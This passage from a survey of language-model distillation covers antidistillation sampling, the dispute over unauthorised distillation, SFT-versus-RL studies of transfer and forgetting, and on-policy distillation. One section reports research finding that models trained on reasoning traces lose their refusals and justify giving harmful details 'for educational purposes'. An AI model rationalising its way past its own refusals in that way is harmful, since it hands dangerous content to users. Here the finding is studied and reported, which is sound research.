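A provider could also show the traces but make them bad training material. Antidistillation sampling does this by changing how the teacher picks its tokens. The provider doesn't know which student someone will train, so it uses a small stand-in model, called a proxy. It also makes a second copy of the proxy and nudges its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the tasks to be protected. In outline, each possible next token $v$ gets the score

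$$s(v) = \frac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\text{teacher}}(v) + \lambda\,\big[\log p_{\text{worse}}(v) - \log p_{\text{proxy}}(v)\big]$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Here $\tau$ is the sampling temperature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. If the nudge towards worse performance makes a token more probable, then training on that token tends to push a student in the same bad direction, so the method picks it more often. The first term keeps the text close to what the teacher would normally write.

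Suppose the teacher gives "so" and "thus" a probability of 0.4 each. The proxy gives them 0.2 and 0.3, and its worsened copy gives them 0.3 and 0.2. With $\tau$ and $\lambda$ both set to 1, the teacher now writes "so" 2.25 times as often as "thus". A reader would hardly notice the change, but over thousands of tokens such choices add up and harm a student trained on the text.

In the talk *Antidistillation Sampling*, the computer scientist Zico Kolter reported that, at one setting, altering the teacher's traces cut the accuracy of students trained on them from 62% to about 45%, while the teacher still solved 80% of the problems. Most of the altered traces looked reasonable, but some contained oddities, such as fragments of code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. Kolter expected that people could get around the method with filters. A stronger setting would harm students more, but it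 would also give paying customers worse answers.

### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

Distillation is common and mostly uncontroversial. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that some, including OpenAI, sell tools for it. The dispute is about developers who break another company's terms of use by training competing models on its outputs, sometimes collected through thousands of accounts.

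American accusations against Chinese developers go back at least to January 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Wildeford, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026).

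Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when it stopped the activity. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this attribution and declined to give more information, citing security.

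In July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors. DeepSeek has said its base model was trained on ordinary web pages that contained text generated by OpenAI's models, which would make some imitation unintentional.

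People disagree even more about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Wildeford sees it as a threat to American security and competitiveness. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* is more sceptical, arguing that the effect on the final product is hard to isolate because modern training has many stages and a developer may use another company's model to write a first batch of data, judge answers or train a small data-processing model.

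The experiments support parts of both views. A thousand traces greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter model at competition mathematics, so two days of the activity that OpenAI described could in principle yield a valuable dataset. But the students in these experiments already had strong base models, and a developer with a weak one would have gained much less. The students were also well below the best models of their time, so their gains can't be extrapolated to a large model that has its own RL and reasoning data. Counts of prompts and accounts don't measure how much the disputed data contributed. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the data.

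## What carries over to other tasks and what is forgotten, 2025 to 2026

Most of the traces in the last two sections came from mathematics, and so did most of the tests. Developers also need to know how such training affects the model's other abilities. It might help with programming or science, where careful checking is also useful, or it might damage abilities that the examples don't exercise. In 2025, several studies found that SFT improved other tasks much less than RL did and caused much more forgetting. Later experiments reversed some of these findings by training for longer or by using different examples and models.

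### A card game with changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used two tasks and changed their rules after training. In the first, the model must combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. In the second task, the model follows walking directions through a city. It trained with compass commands such as "north" and had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test. Both tasks had a version in words and a version with images. Two further tests kept the rules but changed the pictures, from black cards to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

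The researchers trained Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL. For the changed rules, both continuations used the same amount of computation. The figures are the percentages of card games solved, single steps chosen correctly (for directions) and whole routes completed (for other cities).

| What changed in the test | After the first SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
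|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, in words | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, with images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction commands, in words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction commands, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Color of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT lowered every score and RL raised every one, but the size of the effects varied a lot. RL added only about three points in the card game with new values. The test with other cities had just 18 routes. The 1.3% score for directions probably means the model kept writing compass commands whatever the prompt said. None of its training examples used different commands, so ignoring that part of the prompt did not increase its training loss.

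The SFT examples also left out trial and error. Each paired a prompt with a perfect answer that listed the cards and gave a formula. The model in RL could make up to five attempts and learn from feedback on each. When Chu and colleagues added failed attempts and feedback to the SFT prompts, the model still did worse under the new rule, and they concluded that memorization is inherent to SFT. But these prompts still didn't contain long reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what SFT on reasoning traces would do. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which also concerns models that process images, looks for the cause in the data and tries to close the gap with RL by filtering the examples.

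In these experiments, every RL run failed when the researchers skipped the first round of SFT, because the model rambled and the scoring program found no answer to reward. Too much SFT was also a problem, since RL could not fix a model that had already overfit to the training rule.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made a similar comparison with 47,000 real mathematics problems. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base by SFT on traces from the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only traces that reached the right answer. They trained a second copy by RL on the same problems, rewarding only right answers. The table adds three kinds of test. ACPBench tests planning, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as putting a title in double angle brackets, and HaluEval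 tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented facts.

| Test | Before training | SFT on traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

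SFT carried over to science and planning about as well as RL did, but it lowered the programming score and cut the instruction-following score by 27 points. The HaluEval score of 2.3% is suspicious because the test uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing would give about 50%. The low score probably comes more from answers that the scoring program can't read than from a loss of ability.

The changes in wording give some idea of what happened. Huan and colleagues had each model write an email of resignation and checked how the base model would have ranked every token. Only 14 tokens had changed rank in the RL model's text, compared with 158 in the SFT model's. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", so the model was deliberating over a short email as if it were a competition problem. (The SFT model's text was probably much longer, which inflates the count.)

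They also tested over 20 public models and compared each with the model it started from. The RL models mostly improved on tasks that need little reasoning, while all the SFT models listed got worse. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every RL model listed started from a base model, while most of the SFT models started from an instruction-tuned one, which had more useful behaviour to lose. Results also varied a lot within each group. The 7-billion-parameter version of s1 lost far more than the 32-billion one, relative to its gains in mathematics, and LIMO lost no more than one of the RL models did.

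### Eight passes through the data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the most thorough reply in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They used the same base model and teacher as Huan and colleagues, and trained only on correct traces for 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, they saw much the same result, with the model improving a lot at mathematics and only a little at other reasoning, and getting worse at following instructions.

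Ren and colleagues then continued training for eight passes. Scores in programming, science and instruction following fell at first, then recovered and ended above those of the base model. Huan and colleagues had stopped after one and a half passes, or about 138 updates at their batch size, while Ren and colleagues made 640. By this account, Huan and colleagues had tested their model when its scores were near their lowest.

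Answer length moved in the opposite direction, rising sharply early in training, when scores were lowest, and then gradually falling. At first, the student wrote very long answers and kept exploring approaches that led nowhere. Later it checked its work more, explored fewer dead ends and got more answers right. The student seems to learn first to write long traces that often reconsider earlier steps, and only later to recognize when reconsidering is useful.

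Longer training could help because the model makes more updates or because it sees the same examples again. Ren and colleagues separated the two by fixing the number of updates at 640:

| Examples | Passes | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

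The second and third runs used the same amount of training, but training on 2,500 traces eight times worked much better than training on 20,000 traces once. Models overfit short answers quickly, but a trace has thousands of tokens, and one pass is apparently not enough to learn its patterns. Clear overfitting appeared only when the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes. Scores then dropped broadly, even in mathematics, and answers grew longer again.

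Their HaluEval results also support the suspicion about scoring. The base model scored 54.7% in their setup, and even the one-pass run in the table reached 75.2%. Too little training probably explains much of the drop in instruction following that Huan and colleagues found, but not their near-zero HaluEval score.

### What the examples contain

Ren and colleagues also changed the examples while keeping the eight passes. One set left out the traces and kept only the teacher's final write-up. Another used the same questions with human-written solutions, which were mostly short, of uneven quality and sometimes missing steps.

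The last set consisted entirely of traces for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 5, 7 and 20 and the target is 72, a trace might start with 20 × 5 = 100, get 79 after subtracting 3 × 7, then go back, start again with 20 × 3 = 60 and add 5 and 7 to reach 72. Such a trace shows how to search and check, but contains no mathematics beyond arithmetic.

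These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base. The last column is the average score that a separate reward model gave to answers to open-ended requests.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
| Problems with traces | 66.0 | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| Same problems, no traces | 17.0 | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 | 2.11 |
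| Same problems, human solutions | 14.0 | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 | −0.45 |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7 | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 1.36 |

Training on Countdown traces improved competition mathematics scores far more than training on clean solutions to real mathematics problems did. It also raised the science score by nine points, though the data contained no science. The student must have learned something about procedure that it could apply to what it already knew. This agrees with the altered-trace studies, in which the order of the steps mattered more than the digits in them.

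Training on clean answers without traces worked better for instruction following and open-ended requests. These seldom need long deliberation, and a tidy final answer is close to what the user wants. Training on the human solutions made the model worse at nearly everything, with little or no recovery after the early dip. Researchers have often used this collection to study how well SFT generalizes, so some of the pessimism about SFT may be due to the poor quality of these solutions.

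The Countdown result depends on the base model. InternLM2.5, which has 20 billion parameters but was initially weaker at reasoning, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME after the same training, and its IFEval score fell by more than 11 points. Training on traces for real problems raised its AIME score to 16.7%, so it evidently had to learn the mathematics as well as the procedure. If the Qwen3 models' pretraining data already included reasoning traces, the Countdown training may only have had to draw out a procedure they had already learned.

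### Larger and smaller students

The same traces had very different effects on Qwen3 models of different sizes. The 14-billion-parameter model got worse at first, then recovered and improved in every area. The 8- and 4-billion-parameter models recovered less. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, including mathematics, and its answers stayed long. Ren and colleagues think it learned to imitate long deliberation without learning how to use it.

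In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of answer over a wider range. They used a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters as the teacher and generated answers to every question with its reasoning switched on and again with it off. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models on one set of answers or the other for a single pass. The table gives average scores on tests with open-ended answers for students trained on 300,000 examples, all of them mathematics.

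| Student | General tasks, no traces | General tasks, traces | Mathematics, no traces | Mathematics, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.8 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 50.8 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 48.6 | 45.5 | 57.5 |
| 7 billion | 66.5 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
| 14 billion | 70.8 | 69.2 | 66.3 | 81.3 |

The smallest student lost most of its ability on general tasks after training on traces, while the largest lost almost none. The loss came from combining traces with a narrow subject. Ren and colleagues gave their 1.7-billion-parameter model only 20,480 examples, all of them mathematics. When Boizard and colleagues used 1.3 million examples on many subjects, students trained on traces outscored those trained on plain answers on general open-ended tasks at every size, by 41.3 to 24.9 for the smallest and 74.2 to 66.1 for the largest. So a very small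 model can benefit from traces if it gets enough of them and they cover the kinds of task it will face.

Traces were 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers, however, so training on them took more computation. In most cases, it was better to use that computation to train a larger model without traces. Traces were worth the extra computation only on open-ended tasks, with students of at least 7 billion parameters. Training on plain answers first and using traces only for the last quarter of the examples took less computation and brought most of the gain. When the two kinds were shuffled together and traces made up less than half of the examples, the student improved in mathematics and still gave short answers. Above half, it began to reason at length about everything.

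### Persistence with harmful requests

Ren and colleagues found one serious problem that longer training did not fix. All three models they tested became much more likely to help with harmful requests after training on mathematics with reasoning traces. They measured this with HEx-PHI, a test of whether a model refuses such requests, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Training on the same problems without traces weakened refusals much less, so the mathematics can't be the cause.

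The base models often refused harmful requests in one sentence. After training on traces, a model would typically begin with a warning, justify answering with a phrase such as "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. A search found such justifications in 67.3% of answers after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before training. During training with traces, their frequency closely tracked the share of harmful requests that succeeded (a correlation of 0.98).

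Longer answers have more room for such phrases, and the correlation doesn't prove that the phrases cause the harm. The researchers' explanation is still plausible. Training on reasoning traces teaches a model to keep looking for another way when it meets an obstacle, and here the obstacle is its own tendency to refuse. The loss of safety may therefore be another case of transfer, with this persistence carrying over to requests the model would otherwise refuse.

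### One attempt and many

Scores such as those above are pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. A model can improve on this measure by succeeding more reliably at problems it could already solve, or by solving new ones. Pass@k, the share solved at least once in $k$ attempts, helps to tell the two apart. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success is

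$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The table uses an invented test with five easy, three medium and two hard problems. Its middle columns give the chance of solving a problem of each kind in one attempt.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 21.5% | 79% |
| After RL | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 45% | 50% |
| After SFT on traces | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 32% | 99% |
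| After SFT, then RL | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 65% | 100% |

The RL model scores twice as high as the base model with one attempt per problem, but clearly lower with 64. RL has made it reliable on the easy problems, but it no longer produces the unusual approaches that occasionally solved a medium one. SFT improves the one-attempt score less, but the model now solves every problem at least some of the time, which gives later RL correct solutions to reinforce.

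Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, found a similar pattern in public models. They sampled 256 solutions to each problem, grouped solutions with similar text, and counted the groups. For models with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2024, the averages per problem were:

| Model | Distinct right solutions | Distinct wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 |
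| RL | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| SFT (DeepSeek's distilled model) | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 |

RL nearly halved the variety of wrong solutions and slightly reduced the variety of right ones. SFT increased the variety of right solutions fivefold but left most of the wrong ones in place. Combining them gave the advantages of both, which is a good argument for the usual order of SFT before RL.

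The pattern doesn't always hold. In a programming test with larger models, SFT also reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions from 54.4 to 8.4. A model that is right more often will tend to produce more distinct right solutions because more of its 256 attempts count as right. These were also finished models from different developers, who used different data and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effects of SFT and RL, whereas Huan and colleagues' experiment did.

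### Why SFT forgets more

SFT can teach a model text that it would never have written, whereas RL can only reinforce text that the model already writes at least occasionally. This lets SFT introduce new solutions, but two studies suggest that it also causes forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used many different settings to train dozens of copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They tested each copy on its new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. The copies trained with RL learned the new task with almost no loss on the unrelated benchmarks. Those trained with SFT could learn it equally well but lost much more, especially in mathematics.

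The researchers looked for a quantity that would predict the loss, whatever the method. The best one was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

They studied this with a small network that is shown a handwritten digit and has to answer with any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.60, "8" 0.20 and "9" 0.20 (these numbers are invented). Both "4" and "8" are correct. RL rewards both and mainly lowers the probability of "9", so the probabilities might become 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01. If the SFT label happens to be "8", they become 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both networks are now right 99% of the time, but the divergence from the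 original is 0.43 after RL and 2.74 after SFT, because SFT also moved almost all of the probability of "4" to "8", which the task did not require.

In this small setting, one curve relating forgetting to divergence fitted both the RL and SFT runs and explained 96% of the variation, compared with 71% for the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would change the small network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL did about as well as RL. The choice of target answers therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

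Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown and measured how much performance dropped on the other tasks, including safety tests. SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter teacher caused the most forgetting, while RL caused no noticeable drop. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model learned less of the new task.

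Their explanation uses the two directions of the KL divergence. SFT averages over the target's answers, so the model has to give some probability to each of them, even those far from anything it writes. RL averages over the model's own answers, so an answer the model never writes has no effect. In a simulation with bell curves, RL forgot more than SFT when the model was a single curve that had to move from the old task to the new one, as one might expect, since RL can concentrate on the new task and abandon the rest. But when the model had two curves, one for old abilities and one free to move, RL shifted only the free one. SFT drew probability away from the old curve to cover the new answers, and lost 12% of its overlap with the old task. Large language models have many separate abilities, so they are presumably closer to the second case.

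One result doesn't fit the first study so well. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on correct answers that the original model had written itself. Such answers ought to require very little change, yet the model still forgot much more than with RL. The likely reason is that a fixed collection contains only a few answers to each question, and repeated training pulls the model towards those exact texts. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially and cost less than RL. (Methods in which a teacher corrects the student's own text develop this idea further.)

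### Where the studies disagree

Training length explains most of the conflict between the results of Huan and colleagues and those of Ren and colleagues. Both groups used the same base model and teacher, with similar problems. Ren and colleagues reproduced the poor result early in training, then improved on it by training longer.

The conflict with the card-game results comes mainly from the training data. Chu and colleagues trained on bare formulas under one fixed rule, while Ren and colleagues trained on long traces that included trial and error. The results with and without traces suggest that this difference has a large effect. But no one in these studies trained a model on traces and then changed the rules of the game, so a model trained on traces might also keep applying the old rule.

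The studies of forgetting started from instruction-tuned models, while Ren and colleagues started from base models. A base model has few assistant behaviors to lose, so a five-point gain on IFEval does not show that the training is harmless to a finished assistant. Their safety result suggests that it can do harm, since the base models lost even their modest tendency to refuse. Someone adding mathematics to a finished assistant should therefore give more weight to the forgetting results than to the recovery.

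It is also unclear whether RL is better than SFT at the new task itself. Huan and colleagues found a small advantage for RL in mathematics. Ren and colleagues compared the two methods using the same problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on other tests were mixed. They warn that the total computation differed and that RL is sensitive to the choice of reward.

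### Reasoning models that stop reasoning

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to write out its reasoning. Companies often adapt a small reasoning model with their own questions and answers, which seldom include reasoning traces. To test the effect, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for three passes on chemistry questions with short explanations and answers. They then counted how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty trace.

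Qwen3 and Nemotron stopped writing reasoning traces altogether on chemistry questions. Their accuracy there kept rising, to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change. The habit also weakened on other tasks. On GSM8K, Qwen3 could still reason well but often didn't. It wrote a complete trace for only 60% of the problems and got 98% of those right, but it solved only about half of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 80%.

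A reasoning model's chat template puts special markers around the trace, and a developer whose data has no traces can either omit the markers or leave them empty. When fine-tuned with empty markers, the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 still produced traces for 71% of chemistry questions and all GSM8K questions, compared with 0% and 58% without markers. Qwen3 did better on GSM8K without the markers. For three of the four models, their template's default format was not the safer one.

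The simplest remedy is to change the loss mask. If the empty trace counts towards the loss, the model learns to close its reasoning trace immediately after opening it. Twist and colleagues kept the empty markers in the text but left them out of the loss, so the model trained on the answer without learning to skip the trace. Qwen3 and Nemotron then reasoned on nearly all GSM8K and programming problems and kept their traces on many more chemistry questions. The Llama model kept a complete trace for 54% to 62% of chemistry questions but became less accurate on GSM8K.

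The researchers also had GPT-5-mini write traces for the chemistry questions. Training on these traces gave Qwen3 better chemistry scores than masking did (55% at best, against 44% to 47%) and restored the Llama model's traces almost completely. But it worked worst for Olmo 3, which then wrote complete traces for only 22% of GSM8K problems, compared with 69% under the better of the two masks. Olmo 3 mostly began its traces but failed to finish them properly, usually well before the length limit, and none of the remedies fixed this.

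## Letting the student write and the teacher correct, 2023 to 2026

SFT trains a student on text it didn't write, but in use the student has to continue its own text. An early mistake may lead it into situations that the examples never covered. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by having the student write an answer and the teacher score every token of it. Training then adjusts the student based on those scores. Researchers first applied the idea widely to language models in 2023, and several developers of large models now use it after a first round of SFT.

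### How errors build up

Ross and Bagnell studied this problem before chat models existed, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). They looked at programs that learn by copying an expert, such as a human player of the racing game Super Tux Kart. Standard supervised learning assumes that training and test situations come from the same source, but in a race the program's steering determines the views it gets next. If it drifts towards the edge of the track, it gets a view that is rare in a good driver's recordings, and it steers even worse. Ross and Bagnell showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

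Suppose a student picks a wrong token with probability $\varepsilon$ at each position as long as its text is still sound, and that every token after the first wrong one is wrong too. The expected number of wrong tokens in a text of length $T$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big] \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

where the approximation holds while $\varepsilon T$ is small. With one mistake in 10,000 tokens, the figures are:

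| Length of text | Wrong tokens if the student recovers at once | Wrong tokens if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3,679 |

A text ten times as long has ten times as many errors in the first case and nearly a hundred times as many in the second. (The growth slows in the last row because a text can't contain more errors than tokens.)

This is a worst case, and real models often recover, especially reasoning models that have learned to check their work. Some researchers argued that the mismatch may not be critical for language models, while others found that it leads to poor text. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds, gradually replacing the expert's decisions with the learner's. In a later method, DAgger, the learner acts and the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Song and Zheng (2026),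 in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that this slows the growth of errors only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can learn from the advice.

### One round of training

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer in a single pass and computes the probability it would have given to each token, with the student's earlier tokens as context.
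3. For each token, a program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. An update makes tokens with a positive score more probable and tokens with a negative score less probable.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

In this example, the rectangle has a perimeter of 40 and an area of 91, and the student model's first step mistakenly uses the full perimeter instead of half. The probabilities are invented.

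| Student's text, with the scored token last | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sides add up to 40 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −3.56 |
| and multiply to 91, | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| so they solve x² − 40 | 0.98 | 0.90 | −0.09 |

Nearly all of the correction falls on the first "40", where the mistake happened. The teacher assigns the second "40" quite a high probability because it follows from the first. *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a real example. A small Qwen3 model was asked a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt, but it treated the problem as pure arithmetic. The larger teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

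RL also trains on the student's own text, but it usually gives one reward for the whole answer, so the student needs many attempts to learn which step was wrong. SFT provides a target for every token, but on text the student didn't write. On-policy distillation combines the student's own text with feedback on every token. It also doesn't need finished answers, since the teacher can score the beginning of an answer without the rest.

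### Two directions of the KL divergence

The score in step 3 comes from one of the two directions of the KL divergence. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, they are

$$\text{forward: } \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The forward divergence averages over what the teacher would write, and the reverse divergence over what the student would write. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical, but minimising them produces different students when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly.

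The Finnish sentence "Hän hukkasi avaimensa" has two good English translations, "He lost his key" and "She lost her key", because Finnish uses the same word for "he" and "she". Suppose the teacher gives each of these a probability of 0.49 and gives the mixed versions, "He lost her key" and "She lost his key", 0.01 each. Suppose the student can only choose the second pronoun independently of the first. It can reliably produce one good translation, but if it sometimes produces the other, it will also produce mixed versions. The table shows the best such student by each measure.

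| | He … his | She … her | He … her | She … his | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Student with the lowest forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Student with the lowest reverse KL | 0.953 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 2.96 | 0.67 |

The first student spreads its probability and gets half of its translations wrong. The second is right 95% of the time but almost never writes "She lost her key". This omission makes the forward divergence large, because the teacher often writes that translation. Its term alone is 0.49 × log(0.49/0.0006), or about 3.3. The reverse divergence weights each translation by the student's own probability, so a good answer that the student hardly ever writes adds almost nothing. The first student writes a mixed version half the time, which adds 0.5 × log(0.25/0.01), or about 1.6.

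SFT on answers sampled from a teacher minimises the forward divergence. The reverse divergence suits on-policy training because it is averaged over the student's own text. But a developer can choose the text and the divergence separately, for example by using the forward divergence at each position of text the student wrote.

### MiniLLM and generalized knowledge distillation

Two studies from June 2023 introduced different versions of the method. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) minimised the reverse divergence over complete answers with a form of RL. Each token's score also included the scores of the tokens after it, which penalised early choices for problems they caused later. The students had 120 million to 7 billion parameters, and the data came from the human-written Dolly collection.

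GPT-4 compared the students' answers with reference answers. An OPT student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60.7 when it wrote the text and the teacher corrected it, compared with 52.7 for matching the teacher's probabilities on fixed text and 51.0 for training on the teacher's answers. The scores for a LLaMA student with 7 billion parameters were closer, at 76.4, 73.7 and 73.6 in the same order, possibly because a larger student can keep more of the teacher's answers.

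Gu and colleagues also measured how errors build up in GPT-2 models. The excess error kept growing as the text got longer with the older methods, but with MiniLLM it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

However, training was unstable without precautions. The smallest student soon learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless text that the teacher gave a high probability. The researchers prevented this by adjusting the scores for length and by using both the teacher and the student to choose each token during training. Without the length adjustment, the student's overlap with reference answers fell from 27.4 to 17.4 ROUGE-L points.

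Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, used a simpler update. Their generalized knowledge distillation treats the student's text as fixed once the student has written it, then compares the two models' probabilities at each position. This makes each update much like ordinary supervised training. The loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fixed text}}[D] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{student's text}}[D]$$

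where $D$ is any divergence between teacher and student, averaged over the tokens, and $\lambda$ is the share of text that the student writes. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 with the forward divergence gives the older word-level distillation.

The students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. Training on the students' own text produced gains 2.1 times as large as those from older distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times as large in translation and 1.9 times as large in school mathematics. The smallest student summarised better when trained on its own text with 5% of the articles and no human summaries than when trained with an older method on the full dataset.

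The best divergence depended on the task. Reverse KL was much better than forward KL for instruction tuning, forward KL did well in mathematics, and measures between the two were best for translation. Moving from forward to reverse KL also made the summaries less varied. Training on the student's own text beat training on fixed text across the tasks, a more consistent effect than that of the choice of divergence.

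### Qwen3's smaller models

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the family's six smaller models were trained with on-policy distillation. The models first learned from teachers' answers with and without reasoning traces. They then wrote their own answers and were trained to match the probabilities of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. The report also compares this second stage to RL on mathematics and programming, with both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

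| Training | AIME 2024 | Solved at least once in 64 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' answers only | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Followed by RL | 67.6 | 90.0 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores than RL with a tenth of the GPU hours. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, though, and the Qwen developers had used RL to train their large models. The report also concludes that distillation, unlike RL, widened the range of problems the student could solve. The evidence for this is thin, because the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 is a single problem, and the difference on AIME 2025 was also one problem.

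### The Thinking Machines experiments

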